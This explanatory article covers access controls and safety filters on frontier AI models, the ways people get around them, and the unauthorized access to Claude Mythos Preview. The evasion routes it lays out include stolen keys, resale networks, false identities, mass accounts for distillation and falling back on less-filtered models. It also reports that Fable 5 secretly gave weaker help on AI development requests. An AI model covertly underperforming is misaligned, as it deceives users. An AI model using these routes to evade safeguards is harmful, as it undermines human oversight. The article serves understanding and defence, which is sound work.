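# Bypassing access controls on safety-filtered AI models

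## What stands between a user and a powerful AI model?

Developers of the most capable AI models mostly run them on their own servers and let customers use them over the internet, through an app or an API, which lets one program call another. Every request therefore passes through machines the developer controls, where the developer can add safeguards. Access controls are rules about who may use a model, which version they may use and from where, together with the checks that enforce those rules. A safety filter, which developers usually call a classifier, is a separate AI system that inspects requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Safety training changes the model itself so that it declines harmful requests whether or not a filter is running.

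Access controls, filters and safety training can each fail without the others failing. An access breach occurs when someone uses a model, or a version of it, that they have no right to use. A filter bypass is an exchange that the filter should have blocked but did not. A safety-training failure occurs when the model complies with a request that its training should have made it refuse. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's filters, safety training or both. Someone who logs in with another person's credentials has committed an access breach, but has not jailbroken the model.

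One example is a pair of models that the American company Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), they are two configurations of a single model with the same weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Fable 5 is for the general public and runs with filters. Mythos 5 has some of those filters lifted. At launch, only vetted partners could use it, beginning with the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic suspended both models later that month and has since restored them.

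### From login to answer

Suppose a penetration tester, someone companies pay to break into their systems, wants a working exploit for a flaw in a client's server. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to take control of the machine. Using one on the server is routine work for the tester but a crime for anyone without the client's permission.

A tester needs an account and may have to prove their identity before using the model. Anthropic asks for a government photo ID when users want certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks, and its *Identity verification on Claude* limits the use of that data to confirming who the person is. The check links an account to an ID and a face, but it can't show what the person intends or whether someone else will use the account later.

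Developers try to close that second gap with checks on the login. OpenAI requires individuals in its security programme to own a physical security key whose secret cannot leave the device. Software normally logs in with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic requires organisations in its *Cyber Verification Program* to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Such rules make a stolen or shared login less useful, but they do not correct mistakes in vetting. OpenAI recently removed some individual accounts from its programme because of a technical fault in its verification process, and asked their owners to apply again. It did not say in its notice whether anyone unsuitable had gained access.

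Limits by region and type of customer apply at the same stage. OpenAI does not offer its security programme everywhere. Anthropic at first gave Mythos 5.1, the September successor to Mythos 5, only to a set of US organisations, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the factors that can lead the company to turn an organisation down. They are the nature of the work, the legal environment, the risk that someone diverts the capability or compels access to it, and whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Reviewers can look up a company register or a testing certificate, but they cannot follow the model's output once the customer has it. OpenAI forbids customers to resell or pass on this access, and Anthropic requires a separate application for work on behalf of clients,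 which the tester in the example would have to make. A login check cannot show whether the customer is keeping to these contract terms.

The request also names a model, and the server checks that name against a record of what the account may use. This check determines whether the tester gets Fable or Mythos. Even after an organisation is approved, an administrator usually has to assign access to particular people or projects. At OpenAI, someone must also enable the looser safeguards, and for its newest models must do so for each request. These steps keep the number of people with special access small. But the server checks only permissions at this stage, not the content of the request, and if the record is wrong, the later safeguards will treat an intruder as an approved customer.

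The next barrier is a filter on the request. For cybersecurity, Anthropic runs this filter in two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model trained for this, and the results from both stages determine whether to block the conversation. The filter therefore uses more information than the text alone, but it cannot establish who wrote the request.

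This matters a good deal in security work. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware;
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and exploit development;
- low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems;
- benign use, such as debugging.

According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful requests in the high-risk category differ in their context, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A filter cannot check either, so the company chose to block the whole category on Fable 5, including requests from legitimate testers, along with a band of requests that are probably harmless. It intends these blocks to last until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are acting in good faith.

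If the filter passes the request, or the developer has lifted the filter, the model can still decline because it has been trained to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives figures that suggest how much this training contributes. In August 2026, OpenAI began offering approved defenders its GPT-5.6 Sol model without the system-level cyber filter. On an internal set of advanced requests, including exploit chains and ways around authentication, the model completed 1.5% with the filter on and 2.0% with it off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built on GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

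For requests as blatant as these, trained refusals provided nearly all the protection, and the filter added little. This may not hold for milder requests or for requests disguised to get around the training. The test also measures how often a model responds, not how often the response works. Like the filter, a model trained to refuse cannot verify the tester's claim that the client has given permission, even though it has access to the whole conversation.

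A filter on the answer is useful because an innocent-looking question can have a dangerous answer. Anthropic trained its cyber filter on exchanges, with extra weight on long, multi-step tasks, and the filter can intervene partway. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, it flagged 407 of 410 attempts with Fable 5 after an average of 27 turns, so some of the work was already under way. The filter cannot control what the user does with an answer afterwards, or catch a fragment that becomes harmful only when the user joins it to something from elsewhere.

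Logs allow requests to be reviewed after the model has answered. Anthropic keeps traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A reviewer can piece together messages that looked harmless individually, but by then the user already has the answers. Review also depends on how the customer connects. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so Anthropic restricts its security programme there.

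### One model, two sets of safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic considered Mythos Preview, the predecessor of these models, too dangerous for wide release. Only about 40 organisations were getting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Two months later Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, relying on new filters in three areas.

The cybersecurity filters cover the exploitation of software flaws and other steps of an attack, such as reconnaissance and moving between machines. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but for Fable 5, Anthropic extended the block to most biology and chemistry requests. It worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with risky research, and it had found that the model could do real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how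 a genetic change would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy. They beat specialised protein models without training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. The last area the filters cover is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

The system card adds a fourth area, the development of frontier AI models. When first released, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with this work without telling the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that this angered developers and researchers. Dean W. Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst, called the practice "shockingly hostile". Anthropic backed down within days, and since 11 June the system card has described the same visible treatment for these requests as for those in the other three areas.

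That treatment, called fallback, passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In Anthropic's apps, the request goes automatically to Claude Opus 4.8, at the time the company's next most capable model, and the user is notified. Developers who call Fable 5 through the main API get a block and a stated reason by default, but can opt in to fallback. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback.

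Fallback protects only to the extent that the second model is weaker. When asked to build working exploits from known crashes in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a test in which a model must reproduce a known flaw from a description, where they scored 83.8% and 78.1%. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* overstated the difference by saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The system card argues more modestly that, since the filters fired consistently in testing, Fable 5 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8, which was already on general sale with its own cyber filters.

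### Trusted access programmes

A filter that cannot distinguish a security tester from an attacker by the text of their requests will block both, including the tester's legitimate work. The usual remedy is a trusted access programme, which vets users and gives those it approves a version of the model with some filters lifted.

Anthropic lifts filters according to the user's field. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cyber filters. The plan at launch was to give biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cyber filters, so that a virologist would get no extra help with hacking. Access for biologists has expanded slowly. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced the first participants in a programme set up with the US government, while other researchers in biology and chemistry stayed on the weaker Opus models. Anthropic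 also rewrote the biology filter over the summer, but The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallback. OpenAI has a similar scheme, and its *Trusted access for life sciences* asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its single level of access for security work with three. Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations and covers tasks such as malware analysis and incident response. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development, and is open only to organisations, with at most 75 users in each. The tester's firm must show, for instance, an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability, and attest to background checks and company-controlled devices.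 Specialized Access, with at most 25 users, is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Anthropic still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage at every level. Its current top model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is available only through the cyber and life-sciences programmes.

OpenAI opened its cyber models to more users earlier than Anthropic did, and now has two access levels above the ordinary account, called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described the split when OpenAI introduced it in August. Blue is for defensive work. Red is for penetration testing and exploit development, and individuals cannot apply for it. In late 2026, Daybreak Blue users still faced the standard safeguards on the newest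 general models, including Astra, whose release OpenAI had delayed after the model reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

| OpenAI model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
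| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in what they provide at their highest access tiers. Anthropic's Mythos and Fable have the same weights but different filters. OpenAI reserves separate Cyber models for Daybreak Red, and it has trained many of the refusals out of at least one of them, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

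### Access control in the safety case

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. For Fable 5, the argument on cyber misuse rests largely on the filters, which Anthropic expects to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. That argument does not cover a partner's copy of Mythos 5, where the cyber filters are off by design. Anyone who obtains a partner's login gets the abilities that the filters withhold from everyone else, without having to jailbreak the model. Overall protection therefore depends on whichever is easier, defeating the filters or gaining a partner's access. Anthropic's list of protections against biological and chemical misuse reflects this by including both the filters and access controls on exemptions from them.

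Even after an intruder gets in, filters in other fields may remain on, somebody may notice the activity in the logs, and the model retains its safety training. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as the company's other recent models. GPT-5.6-Cyber lacks much of that protection, so more depends on keeping the wrong people out. Anthropic has also extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and each approved user adds an account that someone could steal, lend or misuse. Approving almost nobody would reduce that risk, but it would leave most defenders stuck behind the filters, so neither company can solve the problem that way.

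### Downloadable weights

Identity checks, filters and logs run on the provider's machines. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights and enough computing power can run it elsewhere, without an account, filters or logs unless they choose to add them. This is the normal situation for every user when a developer publishes the weights, and anyone who steals private weights can do the same. Anthropic concedes in the system card that a determined, sophisticated state attacker could have a significant chance of reaching the unfiltered biological abilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights. It did not judge that such attackers were making this a priority.

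Once someone has the weights, the only remaining safeguards are what the developer trained into the model or left out of it. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but the holder can remove them with further training. OpenAI did this openly for its own purposes, turning a model that completed 2.0% of advanced cyber requests into one that completed 95.0%. Knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data should be harder to restore, since the holder has to find it and teach it to the model.

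Distillation has a similar result but doesn't require stealing a file. A rival who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to copy some of its abilities, then release that model without safeguards. This is why Fable 5 has a filter against distillation as well as filters for hacking and biology.

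## How do people get access they were not granted?

A company that wants to distil a competitor's model first needs accounts on it, and the competitor has often barred it from having any. A programmer in a country where the model is not on sale has the same problem, and so does a criminal who doesn't want to leave a name. They get in because each check on access relies on an assumption that can be false:

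- whoever holds a key or password is its owner;
- the customer is the person using the model;
- the identity and location that a customer gives are true;
- one account belongs to one person;
- a request that is blocked in one product will be blocked in the others.

Resellers often exploit several of these at once, for example by opening hundreds of accounts under false names and paying with stolen cards.

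### Stolen and shared credentials

An API key works for anyone who has it. Companies give keys to software suppliers, and programmers sometimes leave them in published code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys of every kind.

Anthropic suspects that this person was one of several affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing company data and demanding money not to leak it. In several break-ins, the affiliates stole a company's AI keys from its software suppliers, so even a company with well-guarded systems could lose its keys. They used one such key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Keys in Anthropic's security programme must now expire after seven days. That rule would have ended the thieves' access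 within a week, unless they could also steal the replacement key.

Stolen access costs the thief almost nothing because the owner pays for the usage, and it leads investigators to the owner's name first. Microsoft has gone to court over keys stolen from its customers. A change in behaviour usually gives the thief away. The owner gets an unexpected bill, or an account set up for customer support starts probing other companies' networks. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, wants providers to offer strict spending caps on keys, which would limit how much a thief could use before anyone noticed.

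Account sharing is harder to catch, because the owner has agreed to it and won't complain. Flat-rate subscriptions encourage it. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, a Chinese user estimated that a fully used $200 monthly Claude subscription provides about $4,000 worth of usage at API prices. Someone who splits one subscription among several strangers can charge far less than the official price and still profit.

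### Resale

Split subscriptions supply part of a large market in resold access. Chinese users call the resellers transfer stations. A customer sends requests to the reseller's server, which forwards them from an account the developer accepts and returns the answers. The developer sees only the reseller's account and internet address, so it ends up checking the reseller instead of the customer. If the developer bans the account, the reseller switches to another.

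The most detailed account of this trade is *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026) by Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. It describes a supply chain in which few people handle more than one or two steps. Some register accounts in bulk, others supply phone numbers or payment cards, and the transfer station mainly keeps the pool of accounts working. Its customers include students, professors, individual developers, companies and smaller resellers. This division of labour makes the market hard to shut down, because banning one operator leaves the suppliers and buyers in place, and a replacement can open within hours.

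Buyers typically pay 70–90% less than the official price. Resellers can afford this partly because they collect free sign-up credits, buy other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts for companies and universities. Some use stolen payment cards. An investigation by Matt Lenhard, which Willison summarised in July, also lists disputed card payments and customer-service chatbots that companies have left open to abuse as sources of cheap access. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports similar findings from the security company Okta, including the resale of credits meant for startups. No one has established how much of the supply comes from theft and how much from misusing offers.

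Buyers pay less, but the reseller can keep a copy of every request and answer, which for programmers may include their employer's code. Several Chinese developers told Qian that resellers made more money from selling these records than from selling access, but she could not verify how common this was. In September, Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI company SenseTime had bought records of Claude conversations and used them for distillation. The records came from data vendors, which had obtained them through intermediaries. This supports the claim that such a market exists, but doesn't show how many resellers take part.

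Buyers may also not get the model they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models without disclosing how they get it. They identified services named in the code accompanying papers from two AI conferences, then searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for other projects that used them. They found 17 services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the services, and four services had closed by the time the team finished writing. Because the search started from research papers, the figures reflect use by academics rather than the size of the whole market.

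The team then tested eight models on each of three services, for 24 combinations. To identify a model, they sent it a fixed set of questions and compared its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations matched a different model from the one advertised. In a trial where the researchers knew which model they were querying, this method was correct 96% of the time, wrongly flagging 3% of honest services and missing 5% of substitutions. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly when accessed officially, but about 37% through each of the three services.

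Zhang and colleagues tested only three of the 17 services and warned against applying the result to the rest, although Qian cites their work as an audit of all 17 that found widespread swapping. Four of the eleven matches were to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, so not all the substitutions were downgrades. The study didn't include Claude, but it shows why an advertisement for a restricted model, or a customer's belief that they are using one, is poor evidence that anyone has gained access to it.

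Sometimes the customer doesn't know that resale is happening. According to Anthropic, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says DeepSeek did something similar with selected users of coding tools. Some of those requests contained live passwords and police data. If this account is right, a person could follow every rule and still send confidential material to a company they had never dealt with.

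### False identity and location

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Since September 2025 it has also turned away organisations more than half owned by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* gives distillation as one reason for the change.

To enforce these rules, Anthropic checks details such as the customer's phone number, payment card, billing address and internet address. These show where a number, card or server is registered, and a user can rent or borrow one abroad. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026) reports that this is generally enough to use ChatGPT from China. Claude is harder to use because Anthropic bans suspected accounts more quickly, often without warning. An individual who evades the checks pays for a few subscriptions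 and risks losing the account in the middle of a project.

WIRED found that people in China still get access to Anthropic's models. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Chinese social media quickly filled with posts from people who had tried it. Engineers and academics told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. In *Anthropic's ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders*, Osawa also describes businesses that depended on Claude, from startups to big technology companies.

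Osawa's article was about the photo ID check, which Anthropic had introduced for some users in April. People might get past it by hiring a stand-in, but not by renting a phone number. Qian reports that agents pay people in poorer countries to verify accounts for others. Her evidence comes from informal conversations and desk research, so it is a poor guide to how often this happens. She also points to an earlier black market in registrations for Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by scanning their irises, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. People who sell their identity this way may be held responsible for what others do under their name.

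A company with a foreign subsidiary may be able to get access without posing as someone else. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises a July 2026 report about Ant Financial, the Chinese payments company. According to people familiar with the matter, Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, did not arrange access but let engineers expense personal subscriptions, five employees said. The engineers used VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country.

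Anthropic responded by repeating that it forbids using Claude from China or helping others to do so, and said it was working with partners to find and ban the accounts, The Free Press Journal reported. The Ant case concerns a company supplying its own staff, so it does not show that resellers used corporate accounts. There is less public evidence for that claim. Qian lists corporate discounts among resellers' sources but identifies no company whose account was resold.

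Conflicting account details can be a sign of location fraud, as when an account with a foreign billing address is active during Chinese working hours. National statistics are rougher evidence. Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and Qian hints that rerouted Chinese traffic may be the reason. But Singapore also has many technology companies, so the figure alone doesn't show how much of that use came from China.

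All this concerns Claude models that were on public sale elsewhere. No public evidence shows that Mythos 5, the version with some filters lifted, has been resold in China, although outsiders did gain access to its predecessor, Mythos Preview, in a separate incident. Some people suspected that China might get access to Mythos through SKT, a South Korean telecoms company that had it. FutureSearch found that this suspicion rested mainly on old or minor business ties, and found no public evidence that anyone had passed the access on. SKT denies improper ties.

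### Networks of accounts

Developers can limit how much each account uses and check its requests for suspicious activity. Neither measure works well against someone who controls thousands of accounts, because each account can stay within the limits and look ordinary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers this way. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 700 per account.

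MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They mostly sought material on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions into forms a Chinese censor would accept, and grade answers, which can provide a training signal for another model. Many of the requests looked harmless individually, but they stood out because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill.

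Such patterns show that accounts are working together but not who controls them. To identify the companies, Anthropic used internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It says this data led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

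Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions. The details are specific enough that a wrong accusation should be possible to rebut, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying data, and it competes with the firms it accused. The number of accounts also does not show how many the three companies controlled themselves, because one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Qian argues that Anthropic and the US government both wrongly concluded that Chinese labs built these networks for distillation, when the labs were a few customers in a much larger market.

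None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, later wrote in an April memo that campaigns based mainly in China were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Kratsios also promised to share intelligence on the campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

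In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who said that distillation was common throughout the industry and that the accusation was meant to hold China back. Anthropic accepts the first point, since it distils its own models. It objects to covert, unauthorised copying of a competitor's models, which Tian's first point doesn't address.

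By September, Anthropic had attributed campaigns since February to seven Chinese companies. The totals it gave for five of them cover different periods, so the daily averages below are easier to compare. The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that the counts cover the full three months.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Approximate daily average | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
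| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

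At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. When Anthropic banned one pool, the traffic moved to another. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which is further evidence that the companies shared suppliers.

Anthropic gave no totals for the other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime's purchase of old conversations shows that a lab can obtain a model's outputs without opening an account on it. According to Anthropic, MiniMax resold model access itself through a shell company that offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models and did not disclose its owner. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect conversations for training, which seems plausible because an AI company would otherwise have reason to offer its own models too.

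On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published their own advisory, which named six companies, five of them also on Anthropic's list. The agencies added StepFun and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024. The overlap gives Anthropic's account some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the same companies.

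The agencies went further than Anthropic by claiming that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. Counts of exchanges can't establish that, because they don't measure how much the exchanges improved a model. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the disclosures. It also reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US claims as "groundless and legally unsound".

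Besides blocking accounts, Anthropic has since tried to make Claude's answers less useful to copy. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, and the company has blocked some of the methods labs had used to recover the full text. In October it reported that its measures had cut the data distillers could collect by 90–99%, while its filters blocked harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. These are early results from the company itself, and the labs had adapted to its earlier defences.

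### Uneven safeguards

A developer may guard its newest model closely while still selling older ones with fewer filters. Someone who only needs an answer can use an older model instead of defeating the newest one's filters. The answer will be somewhat worse, depending on the gap between the models.

According to Anthropic, while preparing its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu built hacking exercises from public data on software flaws and wanted strong models to solve them so that it could train on the solutions. It first tried Fable 5, but the cyber filters degraded the results so badly that it gave up. It then moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because its staff judged their safeguards to be weaker. They were right about Opus 4.6, which has no filter that blocks cyber requests. Zhipu mostly used Opus 4.6 to grade the other model's answers.

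Fable's filter worked in this case, but Zhipu still got solutions from elsewhere. Anthropic could add filters to Opus 4.6 or withdraw it, but it cannot control what another company's model will answer. The protection that one developer's filter provides therefore depends partly on its competitors.

In May 2026, Anthropic found a researcher outside the US using Claude to plan work on bird flu, including experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. The researcher hid their location behind a rented American server and an anonymous email address. Anthropic's biology filters block this kind of work on its stronger models, so all the conversations took place on two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The company judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design.

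A model's safeguards can also differ between the platforms where its developer sells it. For example, the human review is missing on Amazon's Bedrock. But Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models applies on other companies' platforms as well as its own, so an attacker cannot avoid it by buying through a cloud company.

Unofficial resellers do not reliably offer a looser version of a model. Zhang and colleagues sent harmful requests, disguised with known jailbreaks, to official and resold models and scored how harmful the answers were. With one jailbreak, the resold versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers than the official one, scoring about 0.67 compared with 0.90. With a different jailbreak, GPT-5-mini scored higher through one reseller than officially, but both scores were very low (0.04 and 0.02). The researchers could not see what was running behind each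 service, so they could not say whether the differences came from filters, settings or a different model.

### What people want the access for

Most of the people in these accounts wanted a good coding assistant, a lower price or training data. Breaking a regional rule to get them does not make the requests dangerous. Okta found bargain hunters and people in blocked regions among the buyers. Lenhard's investigation found similar buyers and some who were collecting data for distillation. The LessWrong user described resale as a lifeline after Anthropic's crackdown on VPNs. Zhang's team traced academic papers that used these services and found that most authors worked in places where access is restricted, such as China. The team declined to treat this use as misconduct in itself.

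Distillation is mainly a commercial offence too, but it can affect safety. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if few of those answers concern either subject, because general reasoning carries over. A company that copies Claude to write better code may therefore end up with a model that can also help with dangerous tasks and lacks Claude's safeguards.

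Criminals use the same channels. A Chinese app studio used resold access to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, through which it talked to at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. In another case, more than a dozen unrelated customers shared one reseller's account. One of them used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The customer proposed to find genes that help the virus evade the immune system and remove them to weaken it. Anthropic's filters allowed the work because of its stated aim, though the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Traces of a previously banned group of accounts helped Anthropic identify the reseller.

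Anthropic came closest to a count when it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. This supports the view that people who evade regional rules mostly do legitimate work, even within a group that Anthropic had singled out for concern. But the review covers only activity that Anthropic could link to those institutions, and careful users who go through resellers are the hardest to link. The individual cases in its September report can't be used to estimate a proportion either, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found.

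Qian argues that a terrorist could plausibly use the same methods as a programmer avoiding a regional block. She doesn't cite a case, and Anthropic's September report describes only one misuse of a Fable or Mythos-class model, an instance of distillation. Her argument is still a reason to care about evasion that looks harmless, because a large market selling accounts to programmers also supplies people with worse intentions and makes them harder to pick out.

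Regional rules can also catch people whom a filter misses. In May 2026 Anthropic banned researchers' accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region. The researchers were using it to redesign toxins within state-supported programmes. Their stated aims were largely medical, and one researcher had deliberately obscured which bacterial and viral proteins the work involved. Anthropic's biology filter let most of the work through by design, because it targets known weapons rather than new compounds that might become either a drug or a poison.

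## How did outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview?

According to press reports, a small group of outsiders began using Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It was not on public sale anywhere at the time, unlike most of the models resellers offer, which anyone in a supported country can buy. One of the outsiders already had access to other Anthropic models through contract work.

### Two weeks in April

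Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions about 40 other organisations. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it wanted defenders to have time to fix such flaws before attackers got similar tools. Fortune had already reported on the model before the announcement, after Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database.

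On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for news of unreleased AI models. To get in, they used one member's access as a contractor and guessed the model's location with the help of information leaked earlier.

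Bloomberg relied on documents and one person, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. This person showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. A demonstration is harder to fake than a screenshot, although a working session doesn't by itself prove which model is answering. The long extracts in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* indicate that the source was also the contractor. The source therefore knew firsthand how the group got in, but also had a motive to play down what the group had done.

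According to the source, the group wanted to play with new models, not to cause damage. It had given Mythos Preview no cybersecurity work, only tasks such as building simple websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. The demonstration Bloomberg described was of Mythos, so the wider claim depends on the source's word.

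Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through an outside vendor's environment, meaning the computer systems set up for that vendor's work. It had no evidence that the access had gone beyond this environment or affected its own systems. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic uses a small number of such vendors to help develop its models. Anthropic had confirmed only that it was investigating, though several outlets treated its statement as confirmation of a breach. The investigation had just begun, so the lack of evidence of wider damage was not very reassuring.

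### What happened afterwards

Press coverage since April cites no finding by Anthropic on how the group got in, how long the access lasted or what each member did with the model. The reports that address these points conflict.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published in Fortune on 23 April, cited Bloomberg as reporting that the group still had access. The only account of when access ended is in *China may have accessed Mythos* (O'Brien, 2026), published in The Verge in June, which says the group reportedly had access for two weeks before Anthropic discovered the breach and ended it. That figure may just be the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's article, which was also two weeks.

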